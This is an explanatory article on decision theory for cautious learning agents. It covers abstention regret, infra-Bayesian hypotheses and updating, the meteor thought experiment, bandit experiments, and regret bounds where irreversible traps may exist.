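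A cautious agent cannot achieve this if every situation is very unfamiliar. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, all at a distance of 1,000 from the familiar case, and the reward may fall by up to 1 for each unit of distance. The policy might earn 1 in every round or lose 999 in each. An agent that always abstains may miss out on a total reward of 1,000, but a single attempt may lose 999, and the agent cannot learn which case is true by abstaining. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee an average regret that falls to zero in this setting, and conclude that the agent has no choice but to abstain every time.

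The agent can at least abstain safely, because the model guarantees a reward of 0 for doing so. In the flooded dam example, doing nothing has no such guarantee. If abstaining might also lose 999, and the agent had no evidence about which option was safer, it would again have to guess between two untried actions.

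## An infra-Bayesian agent and a meteor it cannot avoid

Cohen and Hutter's guarantees hold only if the true world is on the agent's list of models. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and choice for agents that cannot have the true world on their list. An infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case over some of its uncertainty and averages over the rest. The possibility of an unavoidable, fatal meteor can leave the agent without guidance if it is in the worst-case part, but doesn't affect the agent's choice if it is in the averaged part.

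### When no model of the world is right

Learning theorists call a problem realizable if one of the models on a Bayesian agent's list is exactly right. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) consider this implausible in the real world, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that learns to do well against the whole class may lie outside it, so at least one player may face a strategy outside the class they assumed.

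*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes how badly a Bayesian agent can then fail. On each turn the agent chooses between two actions, one of which gives it less reward, and sees a pleasant or unpleasant signal that does not depend on its choice. The signals happen to spell out a promise in Morse code: if the agent keeps choosing the less rewarding action until a certain turn, a long run of pleasant signals will follow. Suppose the agent's list includes worlds where such promises come true, while every other world on the list makes the message very improbable. The agent complies, but the long run of pleasant signals never comes, and the signals start to spell out a new promise. The agent can waste a substantial part of its life this way, even though it would have learned to act well in any world on its list.

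An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe one part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. Suppose an agent observes a string of bits in which every odd-numbered bit is 0 and the even-numbered bits follow no pattern it could compute. Its hypothesis can be the set of all probability distributions in which the odd-numbered bits are 0. This hypothesis predicts every odd-numbered bit correctly but makes no prediction about the rest.

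In the simplest version of the theory, each hypothesis H is a set of distributions that also contains every mixture of its members. The agent gives each hypothesis a prior weight w and chooses the policy π that maximizes

sum over H of w(H) × min over μ in H of U(π, μ),

where U(π, μ) is the expected payoff of π under μ. If every hypothesis contains a single distribution, this is ordinary expected utility. If there is only one hypothesis, it is maximin with H as the uncertainty set.

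### Two places to put the meteor

When Kosoy and Appel published the theory online, a reader asked about an agent that plays slot machines while a meteor might smash through the ceiling at any time. The reader wanted the agent to ignore the meteor and keep playing. The reply was that it would if it gave, say, 95 percent of its prior weight to the game continuing as normal and 5 percent to a second hypothesis under which anything could happen. Under that second hypothesis, the worst case is death whatever the agent does, so the hypothesis adds the same amount to every action's score and doesn't affect which action the agent chooses. A meteor that made everything wonderful forever wouldn't affect the choice either, for the same reason.

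Another reader pointed out that some actions, such as saying "tearful goodbyes", have a little value even if the meteor is coming. An agent that optimized for the worst case would then spend much of its time on goodbyes. The person replying conceded this for an agent whose uncertainty about the meteor is entirely within one hypothesis.

The meteor table shows the difference. Version 2, in which waiting is worth 0.1 under the meteor, can represent the goodbyes. In the "separate" columns, the ordinary day has a weight of 95 percent and the second hypothesis has 5 percent. In the "together" columns, a single hypothesis contains both the ordinary day and the meteor.

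| Action | Version 1, separate | Version 1, together | Version 2, separate | Version 2, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Wait | 3.8 | 0 | 3.805 | 0.1 |
| Gamble | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |

If the two possibilities are separate hypotheses, the goodbyes add 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to the score for waiting. That is far too little to change the agent's choice, as it was for an expected-utility maximizer. If a single hypothesis contains both possibilities, the scores are the same as under maximin, so the actions tie in version 1 and the agent waits in version 2.

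### Learning without abandoning the plan

An agent that takes the worst case over a set cannot simply apply Bayes' rule to each member, because it may then abandon a plan it had good reason to make. Kosoy and Appel illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". Its only hypothesis contains two models:

- In the first, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
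- In the second, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

The best plan that does not randomize is to say "tails" every time, which is worth 0.5 under the first model and 0.75 under the second. Naming the correct side is worth 1 under the first model but 0.25 under the second, so its worst case is lower.

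Now suppose the coin lands heads. Both models assign this a probability of one half, so Bayes' rule leaves them as they were. Saying "heads" earns 1 under the first model and 0 under the second, and saying "tails" does the reverse. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. It no longer accounts for the reward it would have expected under each model if the coin had landed tails, which contributed 0.5 to the plan's value under the first model but only 0.25 under the second.

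Kosoy and Appel's solution is to store each member of a hypothesis as a pair (m, b). The first part, m, assigns weights to the possible courses of events, like probabilities except that they need not add up to 1. The second, b, is a constant that records the value of possibilities the agent has already ruled out. If payoffs f lie between 0 and 1, their value under the hypothesis is

V(f) = min over (m, b) of [m(f) + b],

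where m(f) is the sum of the payoffs weighted by m.

Let L be an observation and g the payoffs the agent would have received if L had not happened. Write V(f, g) for the value of getting f if L happens and g if it does not. After observing L, the agent replaces each pair by

(m, b) → (1/N) × (m restricted to L, b + m(g outside L) − V(0, g)),

where the normalizing term is

N = V(1, g) − V(0, g).

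In the coin example, V(1, g) is the smaller of 0.5 + 0.5 and 0.5 + 0.25, which is 0.75. V(0, g) is the smaller of 0.5 and 0.25, which is 0.25, so N is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The new constants are 0.5 for the first model and 0 for the second. Saying "heads" is now worth 1.5 under the first model and 0 under the second, and saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 1. The worst case is 0 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent says "tails", as it planned.

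If a hypothesis contains only one probability distribution, N is the probability of L and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues confirmed this with the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, a program for simple repeated choices. On four slot-machine problems, it behaved identically to a Bayesian agent with the same single-model beliefs.

### When the normalizing term is zero

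N is the difference it would make to the worst case of the whole plan if the best possible outcome followed the observation instead of the worst. It therefore measures what is at stake, as well as being a generalized probability. If N is 0, the rule divides by zero and the hypothesis gives the agent no guidance.

Suppose a meteor may strike during the night. If it doesn't, the next day is the ordinary day from the meteor table, with all payoffs divided by 10 so that Work is worth 1. A single hypothesis contains both possibilities. The agent wakes up and sees the dawn. V(1, g) is the smaller of 1, for the ordinary day, and 0, for the meteor, so it is 0. V(0, g) is also 0, so N is 0.

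The agent now knows that the meteor has missed, yet its hypothesis still gives it no reason to work. Judged from the night before, the worst case was death before dawn, and nothing the agent does after dawn can improve that. Cohen and Hutter's agent would have dropped a model like this one after seeing evidence against it. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps the meteor in its set as a pair with no weight left on any future event and a constant of 0. If it deleted the pair, it would forget what it could have earned in other circumstances, which caused the trouble with the coin.

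The result is different if the two possibilities are separate hypotheses. After an observation, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by its N and rescales the weights to add up to 1. At dawn, N is 1 for the ordinary day and 0 for the meteor, so the weights change from 0.95 and 0.05 to 1 and 0, and the agent works. Kosoy and Appel prove that this rule holds for any mixture of hypotheses. As long as N is above 0 for at least one hypothesis, the agent has a basis for choosing.

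A single hypothesis would also work if it limited the chance of the meteor. With a limit of 99 percent, N is 0.01, and dividing by N restores the full payoffs of the ordinary day. N is exactly 0 only if the set includes certain death before dawn.

### What the agent treats as unlearnable

Defenders of infra-Bayesianism answer the charge of excessive pessimism by saying that the agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. Suppose it must predict the tosses of a coin. If an adversary fixes the coin's bias once, at the start, the agent can discover the bias and exploit it. If the adversary can change the bias before every toss, the agent can learn nothing about the next toss from past ones, and no strategy is guaranteed to do better than guessing. Similarly, one hypothesis in the prior might put a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke in the next few seconds. The agent can learn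 that this hypothesis fits its experience and plan accordingly.

In practice, however, the designer decides what the agent treats as unlearnable. In one of Aryal and colleagues' experiments, one slot machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism may change both probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, and would keep doing so however often the first machine paid more. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because an adversary could be making the first machine look attractive. But if the probabilities were fixed at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent would forever earn 0.3 less per round on average than it could. To learn that the first machine was better, it would need a separate hypothesis under which the probabilities stay fixed.

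Another experiment measures how much reward this choice can lose. One machine gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better machine also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent puts the safe and risky worlds together in the worst-case part of its beliefs, while the Bayesian agents assign the risky world a probability. The table shows the results for agents that always chose the action with the highest current value.

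| Risky worlds (%) | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99 | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99 | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1 | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1 | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with accurate expectations, and far better than one with badly wrong expectations. Its median regret was 39.6 when most worlds were safe, 99 times as high as the Bayesian agent's. Playing the worse machine in a safe world adds an average of 0.4 to regret, so this is equivalent to 99 bad choices. The agent could avoid this danger, unlike the meteor, so its caution did make it somewhat safer.

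A designer who makes the meteor a separate hypothesis has to give it a weight, which may be as hard to justify as a probability for the meteor. Defenders suggest starting with a prior that favours simple descriptions of the world, then replacing each description that is too complex to use with a broader set that contains it. They add that the exact weights matter less when the agent can learn. If its average regret over the prior is r, its regret under a hypothesis with a weight of 5 percent is at most 20r. This argument helps little when a meteor can strike only once, because the agent has no later rounds in which to correct a bad weight.

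### Small differences in hopeless hypotheses

A hopeless hypothesis with a small weight still counts in the decision unless all actions have exactly the same value under it. With a weight of 5 percent on the meteor, an agent would phone its parents before work if the call lowered its utility by 0.01 on an ordinary day and raised it by 0.3 under the meteor. The expected loss is 0.0095 and the expected gain is 0.015.

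That seems reasonable, but other hypotheses could demand stranger behaviour. One reader worried about an imagined adversary whose power to do harm depends on how much energy is available. An agent that believed in it might burn fuel just to keep it out of the adversary's hands. The reply was that the agent burns the fuel only if

weight of the adversary × gain from burning > weight of a normal world × loss from burning.

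If the hypothesis that there is an adversary has 5 percent of the weight and the alternative has 95 percent, the agent takes a precaution only if the gain under the first is more than 19 times the loss under the second. It therefore avoids precautions against improbable adversaries when the loss would be large, but may still take them when the loss is small. The agent's behaviour also depends on which threats its prior includes. Suppose several hypotheses each predict disaster unless the agent takes a particular action, and each requires a different action. If nothing else distinguishes the actions, the agent takes the one that prevents disaster under the hypothesis with the most weight.

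The constant b offers a way to keep the meteor inside a single hypothesis without letting small differences decide. Defenders note that if hypotheses may depend on the payoffs, maximin can reproduce minimax regret. In the meteor table, one can give each state a constant of 10 minus the best payoff available there. In version 2, this is 0 for the ordinary day and 9.9 for the meteor. The worst cases become

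- Work: the smaller of 10 + 0 and 0 + 9.9, which is 9.9
- Wait: the smaller of 4 + 0 and 0.1 + 9.9, which is 4
- Gamble: the smaller of 2 + 0 and 0 + 9.9, which is 2.

Each result is 10 minus the action's largest regret, so the agent works. As with minimax regret, adding an option such as Dig can change which of the other actions the agent prefers.

### Regret bounds

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, measures an infra-Bayesian learner's regret against the best worst case under a true hypothesis. A hypothesis is true if the world's behaviour always stays within its sets. Let V* be the highest expected reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew this hypothesis. The regret over T rounds is then

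T × V* − the expected total reward.

Several hypotheses can be true at once. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that a learner with low regret against all of them must earn, on average, at least roughly what the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

Suppose the agent faces version 1 of the meteor table every day, and a meteor ruins only the day it strikes. Under a hypothesis that allows anything, V* is 0. Under one that limits the chance of a meteor to 5 percent a day, V* is 9.5. If both hypotheses are true, a successful learner's average reward must approach at least 9.5. The first hypothesis adds no further requirement, because no policy can earn less than 0.

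Appel and Kosoy prove bounds that grow in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, in two settings. One is the robust linear bandit, a repeated choice in which linear equations determine each set of distributions. Their bound there grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class, whereas Kosoy's earlier bound grew with its square. The other setting is a robust MDP that the agent plays in episodes. For T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, the bound is proportional to

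H × √(S³AT).

The best earlier bound grew as T to the power 2/3. With 100 times as many episodes, regret per episode falls tenfold under the new bound and about 4.6-fold under the old one.

The learner forecasts the results of each action with a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that gains wealth if the hypothesis is true and the forecast strays far from it. Another bettor gains wealth when the forecast is too optimistic about rewards. The learner makes forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can win forever, which limits the total error.

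This method is too slow for large problems. Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time learner for a special case of robust linear bandits. Its regret grows as about √T, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that several small generalizations of the problem are NP-hard. In a simpler version of their method, the learner keeps a deliberately narrow estimate of what the adversary can do and plays the action with the best worst case under that estimate. The narrow estimate makes the learner optimistic, so it tries actions that may do worse than it predicts and widens the estimate when they do. It never has to learn about options that the adversary does not use.

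### What the bounds assume about traps

These bounds apply to worlds that reset after each episode. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a hypothesis allows the adversary the same choices in every episode, whatever happened before. A robot could fall down a staircase and lose the rest of an episode, but it would start the next one back at the top. A meteor that ended all later days would violate the 5 percent limit from then on. Only a broader hypothesis, such as the one that allows anything, would remain true, and its guarantee might be useless.

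Learning theorists call an action with irreversible consequences a trap. Plaut and colleagues' agent with two untried actions faced a trap, and no policy for that choice has low regret in both possible worlds. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* says that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of how to act where there may be traps, and describes the general guarantees proved so far for infra-Bayesian learners as "pretty weak".

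A meteor that strikes no matter what the agent does causes no regret, so it is not a trap in this sense. The difficulty comes from permanent disasters that the agent could have avoided if it had known more.
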